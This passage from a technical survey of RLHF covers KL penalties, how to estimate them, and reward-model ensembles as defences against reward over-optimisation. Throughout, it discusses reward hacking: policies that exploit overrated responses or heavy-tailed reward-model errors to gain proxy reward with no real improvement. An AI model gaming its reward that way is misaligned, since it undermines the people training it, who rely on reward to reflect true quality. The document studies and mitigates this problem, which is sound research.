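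Suppose instead that C deserves its score of 3. The optimal policies would not change, because the formula uses only reference probabilities and proxy rewards. Their true values would now equal their proxy rewards, and at β = 1 the penalty would hold the best response to a probability of 12%. The penalty limits the damage from a scoring error, but it restricts a real discovery just as much. The right β depends on how wrong the reward model is, which people can find out only by judging the responses themselves or using a trusted substitute.

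### The penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues tested whether the penalty does anything that early stopping does not. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy reward model of the same size, using several values of β. At any given KL divergence, the gold reward was about the same for every β. A stronger penalty made the policy converge sooner, which had much the same effect as ending the run early.

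Runs with a KL penalty reached a higher proxy reward than runs without one at the same KL divergence. That fits the theory, since the penalised optimum has the highest proxy reward available at its KL divergence. But the extra proxy reward brought no measurable gain in gold reward.

Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be especially sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training. They mostly used PPO's defaults. Even in their runs without a penalty, PPO slowed the policy's drift by limiting each round's step. They did not know why this indirect limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty.

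*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) draws a stronger conclusion, citing the experiment as evidence that the KL term alone is not enough to prevent reward hacking. This is right in that the penalty does not make further optimisation safe. But a policy that settles before the gold reward peaks still avoids the decline. Early stopping can also avoid it, though it requires someone to measure quality during the run and end it in time, whereas a penalty requires someone to choose β beforehand.

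Other results favour the penalty, but most of them show only that it is better than unlimited optimisation. Ziegler and colleagues relied on it to keep text coherent, and the examples of collapse that Korbak and colleagues collected come from training on reward alone. Gao and colleagues compared the penalty with early stopping at the same KL distance, so their finding and these can both be true. A small penalty has also helped in combination with a reward-model ensemble, where the remaining errors are different. The early-stopping result comes from one family of models with a simulated labeller, and the gold reward they measured would not necessarily fall if responses became less varied.

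### When errors have heavy tails

In the worked example, a moderate penalty is enough to keep a bad response rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that for some kinds of error, even a very small KL divergence gives no protection. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The proxy reward is the true value plus an error.
2. Under the reference policy, the error has a heavy tail. Extreme errors are rare, but their probability falls more slowly than any exponential as they get larger.
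3. A policy can then reach any average proxy reward with a KL divergence as close to zero as desired.
4. The true value has a light tail, so a policy whose KL divergence is close to zero has almost the same average true value as the reference policy.
5. So there are policies with enormous proxy rewards, almost no penalty and no real improvement.

The third step is to choose a high threshold t and shift just enough probability for responses scoring above t to have a total probability of c/t. Together, these responses add about c or more to the average score. The resulting KL divergence is roughly (c/t)·log(1/p), where p is their original total probability. With a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises.

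The table shows how much KL divergence it takes to raise the average proxy reward by about 10 points or more. The original probability of a score above t is 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and exp(−t) in the light-tailed case.

| Threshold t | New share of responses above t | KL cost, heavy tail (nats) | KL cost, light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
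| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

In the heavy-tailed case, the policy behaves normally 99.99% of the time and gets all of its reward gain from a few vastly overrated responses. The closed-form optimum doesn't exist in this case, because Z, the reference policy's average of exp(r/β), is infinite.

Errors with light tails can be harmless if they are independent of true value. The factor exp(r/β) then splits into one part for true value and another for the error, so the policy favours valuable responses just as it would with no error. Kwa and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the true value of the policy's responses keeps growing as β falls towards zero if true value has no upper limit.

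Reward models appear to have light tails, yet they still suffer from over-optimisation. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because error and true value are not independent. The two are dependent in the worked example, where the only overrated response is also the worst one. Ordinary over-optimisation can therefore occur without heavy tails, so ruling them out would not make the KL penalty sufficient.

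Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. Most of the scores looked roughly normal, although the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. If a policy produced the best of these 1% of the time, its average reward would rise by less than 0.03 points, a very small gain for the 13.35 nats of KL divergence this would add. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it does not rule out rare extreme scores.

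The theorem also shows only that such policies exist, and training may never find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both reward and KL divergence would grow during training, which leaves room for real improvement. Any reward model with a finite context window has a finite set of inputs, so its scores cannot be strictly heavy-tailed, though they can come close enough for the argument to matter. Capping the reward removes the problem but can cause another when the true stakes are extreme. For example, a stock-trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

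### Adjusting the penalty and adding to it

A fixed β is awkward because its effect depends on the scale of the reward model and the length of training. When Ziegler and colleagues let β adapt towards a KL target, their program calculated after each batch

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

and multiplied β by 1 + 0.1e. If the divergence is 9 nats and the target is 6, e reaches its limit and β rises by 2%. About 35 such increases would double it. A target in nats keeps its meaning when the reward model changes, but the method does not help in choosing it.

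Kwa and colleagues argue that a fixed KL target could be a bad choice if errors in the proxy reward have heavy tails. In their simple model, a policy can change the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits an error, and how extreme that error is. Once the policy reaches the KL target, it can still raise its proxy reward by exploiting more extreme errors and lowering the quality of its ordinary responses to stay within the target. They expect this to leave little or no improvement in true value, but they don't support the argument with a training run.

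Ouyang and colleagues mixed pretraining text into InstructGPT's updates to recover benchmark performance lost during PPO. They added a term γ·E[log π(x)] to the objective, where x is pretraining text and γ sets the term's weight. Raising the KL coefficient β worked less well. Even at 2.0, 100 times the usual setting, performance on two reading-comprehension benchmarks did not recover, and the reward dropped considerably.

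One likely reason is that the KL penalty measures divergence only on responses to the reinforcement-learning prompts. Unlike the pretraining term, it has no direct effect on what the model does with other text. Using the pretraining term requires access to suitable pretraining data.

#### Turning the reward into a constraint

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues studied rewards that combine several scores. Each score may stop being useful at a different point, so no single stopping time suits them all. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, with one score for resemblance to a reference reply and another for matching its intent. In place of human judgment, they used an average of other measures of text quality and variety.

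Optimising either score alone made the evaluation rise and then fall. The turning point is called a proxy point. Because the two scores were correlated, their best combination differed from the pair of proxy points found separately.

One version of their method keeps the policy as close as possible to the reference while requiring each score to match its proxy point. Each score has a learned weight that rises when the score is below that point and falls when it is above. If the score overshoots, the weight can become negative and push it back down. Under the usual objective, a higher score is always better.

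Moskovitz and colleagues report better evaluation results with constraints, but the method needs trusted evaluations to locate the proxy points. Their basic procedure requires several complete runs before the constrained one. Another version searches for the points during a single run but still needs the trusted measure. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied the idea to a single learned reward model, which required first training PPO without a penalty to find where the gold reward peaked. With only one score, that information could also be used to stop training at the peak.

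#### Moving the reference

As a policy improves, a KL penalty towards a fixed reference increasingly holds it back. *WARP*, by Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), replaces the fixed reference with a moving average of the policy's recent weights. If each new version gets a weight of 1% in the average, the reference lags about 100 updates behind. The penalty then limits how fast the policy changes more than how far it moves in total. To keep the model from drifting too far, WARP also merges several separately trained policies and moves the result part of the way back towards the initial weights before starting another round.

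Another approach is to periodically reset the reference to a recent copy of the policy. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) did this in *ProRL* while training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for more than 2,000 steps. They kept the penalty for stability and reset the reference so that the penalty would not stop progress.

Resets weaken the overall KL constraint. If training reaches the closed-form optimum before each reset, every round multiplies the probabilities by another factor of exp(r/β), so two rounds at β = 1 produce the same policy as one round at β = 0.5. In the worked example, that takes the true value from 0.35 to −0.28, although the penalty looks moderate in each round. Resets are therefore safer when the reward is reliable, or when new human comparisons correct the reward model between rounds.

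### A steeper penalty on rare responses

The KL penalty uses the logarithm of the probability ratio, so it grows slowly when the policy makes a rare response much more common. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which uses the ratio itself:

χ² = (E[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − 1) / 2, with y drawn from π

For a response that has become 100 times as probable, the log-ratio is 4.6 and the ratio is 100.

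The ratio matters because it limits how much worse the reward model can get as the policy changes. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a bound that takes a simple form if the prompts stay the same and the reward model's training responses came from the reference policy:

error in average reward ≤ √E[π(y)/π_ref(y)] × typical error on the training distribution

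In the worked example, the typical (root mean square) error is 0.4. At β = 1, the bound on the error is 0.62 and the actual error is 0.48. At β = 0.5, the bound is 2.36 and the actual error is 2.35. As β falls from 1 to 0.5, the KL divergence rises by only about 2 nats, while the average ratio rises from 2.4 to 34.8. The chi-squared divergence is thus a much clearer sign that the policy has moved to responses on which the reward model had little training.

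With both penalties, the optimum has no simple exponential form, but Huang and colleagues show that if rewards lie between 0 and R, it can make a response at most about 1 + R/β times as probable as before. With the KL penalty alone, the limit is exp(R/β). For R = 3 and β = 0.5, these limits are about 7 and 403.

In the worked example at β = 0.5, the combined penalty gives C a probability of 5%, compared with 59% under the KL penalty, and raises the average true value from −0.28 to 0.45. This comparison is slightly unfair because the combined penalty is stronger at the same β. At their best settings, the KL penalty reaches a true value of 0.37 and the combined penalty reaches 0.67. This advantage depends on C, the rare response, being bad. If C deserved its score of 3, the combined penalty at β = 0.5 would give a true value of only 0.63, compared with 2.07 under the KL penalty.

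Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable β, their small change to DPO produces a policy nearly as good as any alternative that the comparison data cover well. The guarantee assumes that the model can represent the optimal policy, and its error bound grows exponentially with the range of rewards. The chi-squared term applies caution where it is more needed, but someone still has to choose how much to apply, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to find the best β from data.

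### Training without the penalty

In 2025, several groups dropped the penalty when training models to reason with verifiable rewards. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained base models with PPO and a reward for correct final answers. They tried the usual ways of including a KL term and got their best results without one. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also left the penalty out of *DAPO*, on the grounds that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it started.

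Both arguments depend on the setting. An answer check doesn't rely on a learned score that becomes unreliable on unfamiliar text, so one of the main reasons for staying close to the reference is weaker. These projects also started from base models without supervised fine-tuning, and there is little reason to preserve the style of a model that cannot yet do the task. Removing the penalty also saves memory and computation. However, a check on the final answer can still reward bad reasoning that reaches the right answer, and it doesn't measure readability or skills outside the training tasks.

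These comparisons don't settle whether to remove the penalty. DAPO also changed several other parts of training, and its step-by-step comparison of improvements does not isolate the effect of removing the penalty. Liu and colleagues kept the penalty in ProRL and found that it helped keep training stable. They suggest that their result differs because their model had already learned to reason before this training, so there was more existing ability that training could damage.

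Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) question the penalty for learned rewards too. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they argue that staying near a reference also suppresses valuable improvement. Their method changes the reward instead of using an explicit KL penalty. It considers a range of plausible corrections to the reward model's scores. For each correction, the regret is the gap between the policy and the best policy under the corrected scores, and the method tries to minimize the largest regret. In practice, this adds a bonus to some sampled responses. The method still measures KL divergence to help set how large the plausible corrections should be.

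In the experiments, the method reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO (a relative of PPO that has no critic) and 1.20 for PPO. A more conventional cautious method, based on the lowest plausible reward, reached only 0.79, so too much caution can lower the gold reward more than over-optimisation does. Because the method also corrects the reward, the experiment does not show that removing the penalty caused the improvement. Peak gold reward also does not measure whether the policy forgot other skills or became less varied.

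### What the penalty costs

A frozen 7-billion-parameter reference model takes about 14 GB of memory at two bytes per parameter. Training a policy of the same size commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter for weights, gradients and optimiser data, or 112 GB, so the reference model adds about an eighth to that figure. If training changes only a small set of added weights, the reference needs almost no extra memory, because switching those weights off recovers the reference policy.

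The reference model also has to process every sampled response once to supply its token probabilities. This forward pass takes roughly a third of the computation needed to train the policy once on the same text. It is usually much quicker than generating the response, because the model can process all the tokens of a finished response in parallel.

Lost reward is harder to see because a policy with too large a β stays close to its starting point and may look stable and fluent, with no sign of the better responses it could have produced. In the worked example, with C correctly scored, raising β from 0.5 to 2 would cut the true value from 2.07 to 0.50. Finding a good β usually means running the training several times and judging the results with people or a trusted gold model, so the search can easily take more resources than the reference model does.

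## Estimating the KL penalty during training

The KL penalty depends on the divergence between the policy and the reference policy over whole responses. Nobody can calculate this exactly for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, point out that a vocabulary of V tokens and a maximum length of T allow up to V^T responses. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 100 tokens per response, that is 10^500. Training programs therefore estimate the divergence from responses the policy has generated, using the probability that each model gives to each token. Several formulas do this, and misusing one can ruin a training run.

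### K1 and K3

For a sampled token, let r = π_ref/π_θ, the reference policy's probability divided by the policy's (θ stands for the weights being trained). The two most common estimates are

- K1 = −log r
- K3 = r − 1 − log r

K1 is the log-ratio from the definition of KL divergence. K3 adds r − 1, which averages zero over tokens drawn from the policy, so both estimates have the same average. Here is a case with only two possible tokens:

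| Token | Policy | Reference | r | K1 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.193 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | −0.405 | 0.095 |
| Average under the policy | | | 1 | 0.144 | 0.144 |

The true divergence is 0.144 nats. K3 is never negative. Its standard deviation here is 0.05, compared with 0.55 for K1, so K1 would need about 120 times as many samples to be equally precise.

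K3 loses this advantage when the policy gives very little probability to a token that is likely under the reference policy. Suppose there are two tokens, and the reference gives each 50%, while the policy gives one 99.9% and the other 0.1%. K3 is 493 for the rare token, and the standard deviation of K3 is about 70 times that of K1. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) warns that the variance of K3 can be infinite.

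### Reward or loss

The KL estimate can go in the reward or in the loss, the quantity that training minimises. PPO traditionally puts it in the reward, subtracting β times the estimate from the score and treating the result as a fixed number. GRPO, a variant of PPO, instead adds β times the K3 estimate to the loss and differentiates it directly.

The two placements give different updates because the gradient of an average over the policy's own responses has two parts:

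∇E[K] = E[∇K] + E[K·∇log π_θ]

The gradient of the expected KL estimate has two parts, one from the change in the estimate for a given response and one from the change in how often the policy writes that response. Putting the estimate in the loss produces only the first part, because automatic differentiation does not pass through the sampling step, while putting it in the reward produces only the second. An estimate that is correct on average can therefore still give a biased update.

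For K1, the first part of the gradient is E[∇log π_θ], which is always zero because probabilities add up to 1, so raising some must lower others. Putting K1 in the loss therefore applies no penalty on average. Its gradient doesn't depend on the reference policy and adds only noise. Putting K1 in the reward gives the whole gradient, since the part it leaves out is zero.

The two-token case shows the size of each error. The gradients below are with respect to the log-odds of A against B. A positive value means the penalty lowers the odds of A, the token the policy overuses.

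| Estimate and placement | Average gradient |
|---|---|
| Exact KL divergence | 0.275 |
| K1 in the reward | 0.275 |
| K1 in the loss | 0 |
| K3 in the reward | 0.025 |
| K3 in the loss | 0.250 |
| K3 in both | 0.275 |

K3 in the reward is too weak here, and it can also move the policy away from the reference. If the policy gives token A a probability of 10% and the reference gives it 50%, the penalty should make A more common. But K3 is 2.39 for A and 0.14 for B, the only other token, so subtracting it from the reward makes A even rarer. K1 avoids this because it is negative for tokens that are less likely under the policy than under the reference, so subtracting it raises their reward.

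A third estimate, K2 = ½(log r)², is a biased estimate of the divergence but gives the correct gradient when used in the loss. In the two-token case, it averages 0.161 and its gradient is 0.275. Tang and Munos, and separately Liu and colleagues, prove that the gradient is correct whenever the current policy generated the responses. ProRL, the long training run with reference resets, used K2 as its penalty.

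The proof covers a single choice or a response treated as one unit. When a response is generated token by token, each token affects which tokens come next, and therefore the later penalties. Tang and Munos show that summing a separate loss for each token misses this effect, even if the gradient at each token is right. If the penalty is part of the reward, a program can include the effect by counting the later penalties against each token.

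### What K3 in the loss penalises

Putting K3 in the loss keeps the policy near the reference, but through a different penalty. At each token, its average gradient is that of KL(π_ref‖π_θ), the divergence with the two distributions swapped. Tang and Munos call this the reverse KL, while most other papers call it the forward KL.

The swapped divergence penalizes a rare response much less for becoming common. When a response is 100 times as probable as under the reference, its gradient coefficient is 4.6 with the standard penalty and 0.99 with K3 in the loss, where it can never exceed 1. When a response is one hundredth as probable, the coefficients are −4.6 and −99. Liu and colleagues therefore expect K3 in the loss to restrain the policy too weakly late in training and to cause occasional very large updates.

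The weak restraint matters most when a reward model overrates a rare response. In the previous section's example, the standard KL penalty at β = 1 gives the rare, overrated response C a probability of 12%. Tang and Munos give the optimum under the swapped penalty as β·π_ref/(λ − reward), where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example, this gives C a probability of 62%. A larger β helps, but the highest true value the swapped penalty can reach is 0.31, compared with 0.37 under the standard penalty.

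The difference is small while the policy stays near the reference. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with a light penalty, and the correct gradient and K3 in the loss gave nearly the same reward at each KL divergence. They then used KL divergence alone to train the same model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, with the two models starting much further apart. K3 in the loss barely reduced the standard divergence, while the correct gradient reduced it steadily. Accounting for each token's effect on later tokens made training faster.

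### The *Comedy of Estimators* experiments

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared the four combinations in full training runs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a set of competition-style questions, with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. The current policy generated five responses to each problem, and a program checked the final answers.

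| Configuration | Average update | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | No penalty | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in the loss | Biased | Stable |

With K1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was unstable at 1 but stable at 0.05, where it performed about the same as without a penalty. The paper's text and a figure caption give conflicting results for Qwen at 0.1. Noise is a plausible cause of the instability, because K1 in the loss pushes down the probability of every sampled response equally, and these pushes cancel only on average. The reward for a correct answer is 1, so at β = 1 this noise is about as large as the reward signal.

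Shah and colleagues then compared the two stable configurations on two sets of mathematics problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were unlike the training data. Using K1 in the reward gave higher scores on all of them. The figures below are its average relative gains over using K3 in the loss, at β = 0.05. A gain of 6% would turn a score of 50 into 53.

| Model | Mathematics | Sciences |
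|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

The gains are consistent in direction, but they are large on different tasks for the two models, so there is little support for a general claim that a correct gradient mainly helps on unfamiliar tasks. The comparison also uses the same β for both penalties, which does not make them equally strong. Since every increase in β lowered scores, K3 in the loss may have done worse partly because it acted as a stronger penalty. Shah and colleagues measured the policies' randomness and their swapped KL divergence, but neither measurement explained the gap.

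A further test with Qwen added each estimate to both the reward and the loss, which makes the average update correct for K3 as well as for K1. All three configurations with a correct average update did better than K3 in the loss alone. This suggests that getting the average update right matters more than which estimate is used, though the test used only one model and one β.

Shah and colleagues used only verifiable rewards, so applying their results to learned reward models is an inference. The algebra holds for any reward, so K1 in the loss will also fail to penalise drift with a learned reward model. The effect on quality is harder to predict. The best run in their code-reasoning experiment had no penalty, but going without one is less likely to work best when the policy can exploit errors in the reward model. The example of response C suggests that K3 in the loss could do worse with such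 a reward model, but these experiments did not test it.

### When an older policy wrote the responses

So far, we have assumed that the current policy generated every response. To save time, many training systems reuse a batch for several updates or let older copies of the policy keep generating while the newest one trains. The average is then taken over responses from a different policy than the one being updated, so none of the four configurations gives the correct gradient.

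The usual correction is an importance weight, w = π_θ/π_old, where π_old is the policy that wrote the response. If a token's probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.5, it gets a weight of 2.5, because the current policy would produce it 2.5 times as often. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* that GRPO omits this weight from its KL term. Multiplying K3 by w before differentiating also supplies the missing second part of the gradient, because w depends on the policy's parameters. In the two-token case, this gives the correct 0.275 even when π_old and π_θ are the same.

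Zhang and colleagues built the correction into a new training method and tested it on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The best version reached 52% with a 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 41% for GRPO and 47% for DAPO, which has no KL penalty. The method also changed the clipping and periodically updated the reference policy, so the result is only weak evidence of how much the missing weight matters.

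Weighting each token separately still doesn't account for its effect on later tokens. The full correction multiplies the weights of all the tokens in a response, but this product quickly becomes too extreme to use as responses get longer. A weight of 1.01 on each of 1,000 tokens gives a product of about 21,000, while 0.99 gives about 0.00004, so a few responses would dominate the update.

A sound update should leave the optimal policy unchanged. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) prove in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* that, within a general class of updates, this requires either the whole-response weights described above or a KL penalty with a suitable baseline (a number subtracted from the reward). The KL penalty works because, at the penalised optimum, reward minus β times the log-ratio is the same for every response. In the earlier example with β = 1, it is 0.52 for A, B and C. Subtracting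 the average then leaves zero for each response, so the update is zero whichever policy wrote them. Cao and colleagues also bound how far the trained policy falls short of the best one, but this bound holds only if the responses cover everything a candidate policy might write.

Even an imperfect penalty can help in practice. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Countdown, a number puzzle, at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20 (roughly, how many updates the generating policy can lag behind). With β = 0.005, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss kept training stable. Training was unstable with K1 in the loss, with K3 in the reward, or with no penalty. The 7-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern on MATH at level 10, and K1 in the reward again scored higher than K3 in the loss.

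### Clipping extreme log-ratios

A few responses with enormous log-ratios can make any KL estimate noisy, so some programs limit each log-ratio to between −τ and τ. This is separate from the clipping in PPO. Tang and colleagues, whose chi-squared bound appears in the previous section, show that limiting the log-ratios reduces sampling noise but also changes the objective. Using more samples reduces the noise but not the error from changing the objective.

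Their rule for balancing the two errors is to clip a share 2a of the log-ratios, the most extreme ones, where

a = √(log(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2nm))

Here n is the number of prompts, m is the number of responses to each, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With four responses per prompt and δ = 0.05, the rule clips about 14% of log-ratios for 1,000 prompts and 4% for 10,000.

These shares are probably too high for training. They come from a worst-case bound on how accurately a sample measures a fixed policy's objective, and Tang and colleagues did not test them in training runs. Clipping also weakens the penalty where it may matter most. With τ = 3, a response that has become 1,000 times as probable incurs the same penalty as one that has become 20 times as probable, so the policy can keep moving towards an overrated response without increasing its penalty. Unlike Shah and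 colleagues' experiments, the theory allows for a learned reward model with errors.

### Cost and library settings

The choice of estimate adds almost no compute, because every version uses the same two log-probabilities per token and a few arithmetic operations. But a bad choice can waste an entire training run, which used eight A100 GPUs in Shah and colleagues' main experiments. It can also mislead researchers tuning β. With K1 in the loss, a larger β adds only noise, so no value will produce a working penalty.

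Training libraries handle the KL penalty differently, and their settings change over time. According to *Lecture 10* on the website for Lambert's textbook, the *RLHF Book*, the open-instruct library uses a fixed β of 0.05 and applies the penalty in the loss. The TRL library once included Ziegler and colleagues' adaptive β but has removed it. Shah and colleagues report that Prime-RL seems to have dropped its KL loss term.

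The recommended way to put K1 in the reward is to turn on the option for a KL penalty in the reward in VeRL and SkyRL, and to leave the KL loss option off in OpenRLHF. Users also have to select K1 as the estimate. These settings may not be the defaults, so a reported β is hard to interpret without knowing which estimate was used and whether it was in the reward or the loss.

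## Training several reward models and combining their scores

The KL penalty keeps a policy from moving too far towards responses that the reward model overrates, but it doesn't correct the reward model's scores. To try to correct them, developers train an ensemble of several reward models for the same task, score every response with each model, and combine the scores into one number for the policy to maximise. If one model overrates bulleted lists and the others don't, the policy gains less from writing lists than it would if that model were used alone.

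How much an ensemble helps depends on how different its members are and on how developers combine their scores.

### Building an ensemble

The method that takes the least compute starts every reward model in the ensemble from the same pretrained language model. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons with the same settings, changing only the random seed. The seed determined the order of the training examples and the starting values of the output layer, which produces the score. Each model trained on all the comparisons because reward models trained on less data perform worse.

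The random seed used to train a reward model can affect whether it gets over-optimised. When Coste and colleagues ran best-of-n with each of the five models separately, it did not over-optimise the model with the highest loss on held-out comparisons, but it did over-optimise some with lower losses. A test on fixed comparisons would therefore not have identified the safest model, which is one reason to use all five.

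The members also need a common zero point. The Bradley–Terry formula leaves it arbitrary, so each member's scores can be shifted by a different constant for every prompt. Suppose one member gives responses A and B scores of 2 and 1, and another gives them 11 and 12. The members rank the responses differently, but the first member's score is lower for both, so an ensemble that takes the minimum follows the first member's ranking. The average is 6.5 for both responses, which correctly shows a tie. A constant shifts every average for that prompt by the same amount, so it cannot change which response has the higher average, but it can distort the minimum, the median and any penalty for disagreement.

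Shifting all of a model's scores by one fixed amount doesn't solve this, since the constant varies from prompt to prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, dealt with it during training by adding a small penalty to the loss:

η·(r(x, chosen) + r(x, rejected))², with η = 0.01

For a given gap between two scores, this favours the pair centred on zero. In the example, the first member's scores would move towards 0.5 and −0.5, and the second's towards −0.5 and 0.5. The minimum would then be −0.5 for both responses, so they would tie, as they should. Reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as whether a summary is factually correct, don't have this free constant.

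### Three rules for combining scores

For J members with scores r₁ to r_J, the three main rules are:

- Mean: (r₁ + … + r_J) / J
- Minimum, also called worst-case optimisation: the lowest of the J scores
- Mean minus λ times the variance, also called uncertainty-weighted optimisation. The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ sets how heavily disagreement counts.

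If five members score a response at 2.0, 1.8, 1.9, 2.1 and −0.5, the mean is 1.46 and the minimum is −0.5. The squared distances from the mean add up to 4.85, so the variance is 0.97. With λ = 0.5, the combined score is 1.46 − 0.5 × 0.97, or about 0.97.

The table compares it with two invented responses, one that a single member hugely overrates and one on which all five members agree.

| Scores from five members | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
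|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 1.8, 1.9, 2.1, −0.5 | 1.46 | −0.5 | 0.97 |
| 0.2, 0.0, 0.1, 0.3, 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.0 | −0.77 |
| 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

The mean ranks the response with the 5.0 above the one that every member scores at 1.0, so a policy can still gain reward by exploiting a single member. Both cautious rules reverse that order. But they also rank the response with four high scores below the one with unanimous scores, which is right only if the single low score reflects a real fault. The minimum is harsher here because the lowest score alone sets the combined score.

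The variance rule can give a response a lower score than any of the reward models did, as it does with −0.77. It also depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so a value of λ that suits one set of reward models may not suit another. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this scale problem by subtracting the standard deviation, which doubles along with the mean. Their rule would give the first response a score of 0.47.

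### Five seeds and a simulated labeller

Coste and colleagues tested all three rules with the gold-model method. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and most of the reward models had 44 million. The gold model, a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences, labelled responses to 46,000 prompts. In half of the experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among human labellers.

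The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 samples per prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 8.4 nats from the initial policy. Compared with the average result from a single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Neither cautious rule showed any over-optimisation, but averaging the scores did when the labels were noisy.

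These percentages make the improvement in the answers look larger than it is. A reward's zero point is arbitrary, and the percentage gain depends on where it lies. Coste and colleagues also counted how often the gold model scored the ensemble's choice higher than a single model's, where 50% would mean no difference. With noisy labels, the figure was 58% under all three rules. With 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, it was 72% for the mean and 74% for the variance rule. The noisy condition also favours ensembles somewhat, because over-optimisation was hard to produce with clean labels at this number of samples.

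Under PPO, the ensemble's main benefit was that a small KL penalty was enough to stop over-optimisation. Without a penalty, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of gold reward, and the result held when the researchers extended the runs from 3,000 to 10,000 steps. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which reduced gold reward considerably.

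The variance rule worked by limiting disagreement among the members. When PPO maximised the members' mean score on noisy labels, the variance of their scores rose to about two and a half times its starting value, as the policy moved to responses that some members overrated. With even a small variance penalty (λ = 0.1), it rose by only about 20%.

Ensembles of four reward models did noticeably better than ensembles of three, and five did about as well as four. Most reasonable values of λ worked. The gains held when Coste and colleagues used larger reward models and more data, so an ensemble provides a benefit that a larger reward model doesn't. They collected all the comparisons in advance, and left open whether an ensemble would help as much if people kept labelling new responses from the policy.

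### Different pretraining and human labels

Reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model may make the same mistakes. To measure how much this matters, Eisenstein and colleagues at Google pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five differed only in the seed, which controlled the initial weights and the sample of text they trained on. The researchers then fine-tuned each one five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per task and size. Two of the tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying as a helpful assistant, used human comparisons. The third was summarising news, with summaries rewarded for agreeing with their source.

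The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data. For the 3-billion-parameter models on Reddit summaries, accuracy averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models disagreed much more about responses selected for high scores. When one model picked the best of 64 summaries, its own average score rose by 2.21 points. The average rose by 1.96 points when other models from the same pretraining run scored those summaries, and by 1.68 points when models from different runs did. About a quarter of the gain therefore disappeared under scoring by models from different runs, and less than half of that disappeared under scoring by models from the same run. Two models from different runs chose the same best summary out of 64 26% of the time, compared with 43% for two models from the same run.

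Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five reward models, varying either the fine-tuning seed or the pretraining seed. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the best-of-n response beat one from the starting policy, according to a larger reward model. They used n = 64 for summaries and n = 32 for assistant replies.

| Task and reward-model size | Single model | Fine-tuning seeds, mean | Pretraining seeds, mean | Pretraining seeds, minimum |
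|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220M | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 | 72.7 |
| Summaries, 770M | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 | 84.1 |
| Summaries, 3B | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 | 88.3 |
| Replies, 220M | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 74.1 |
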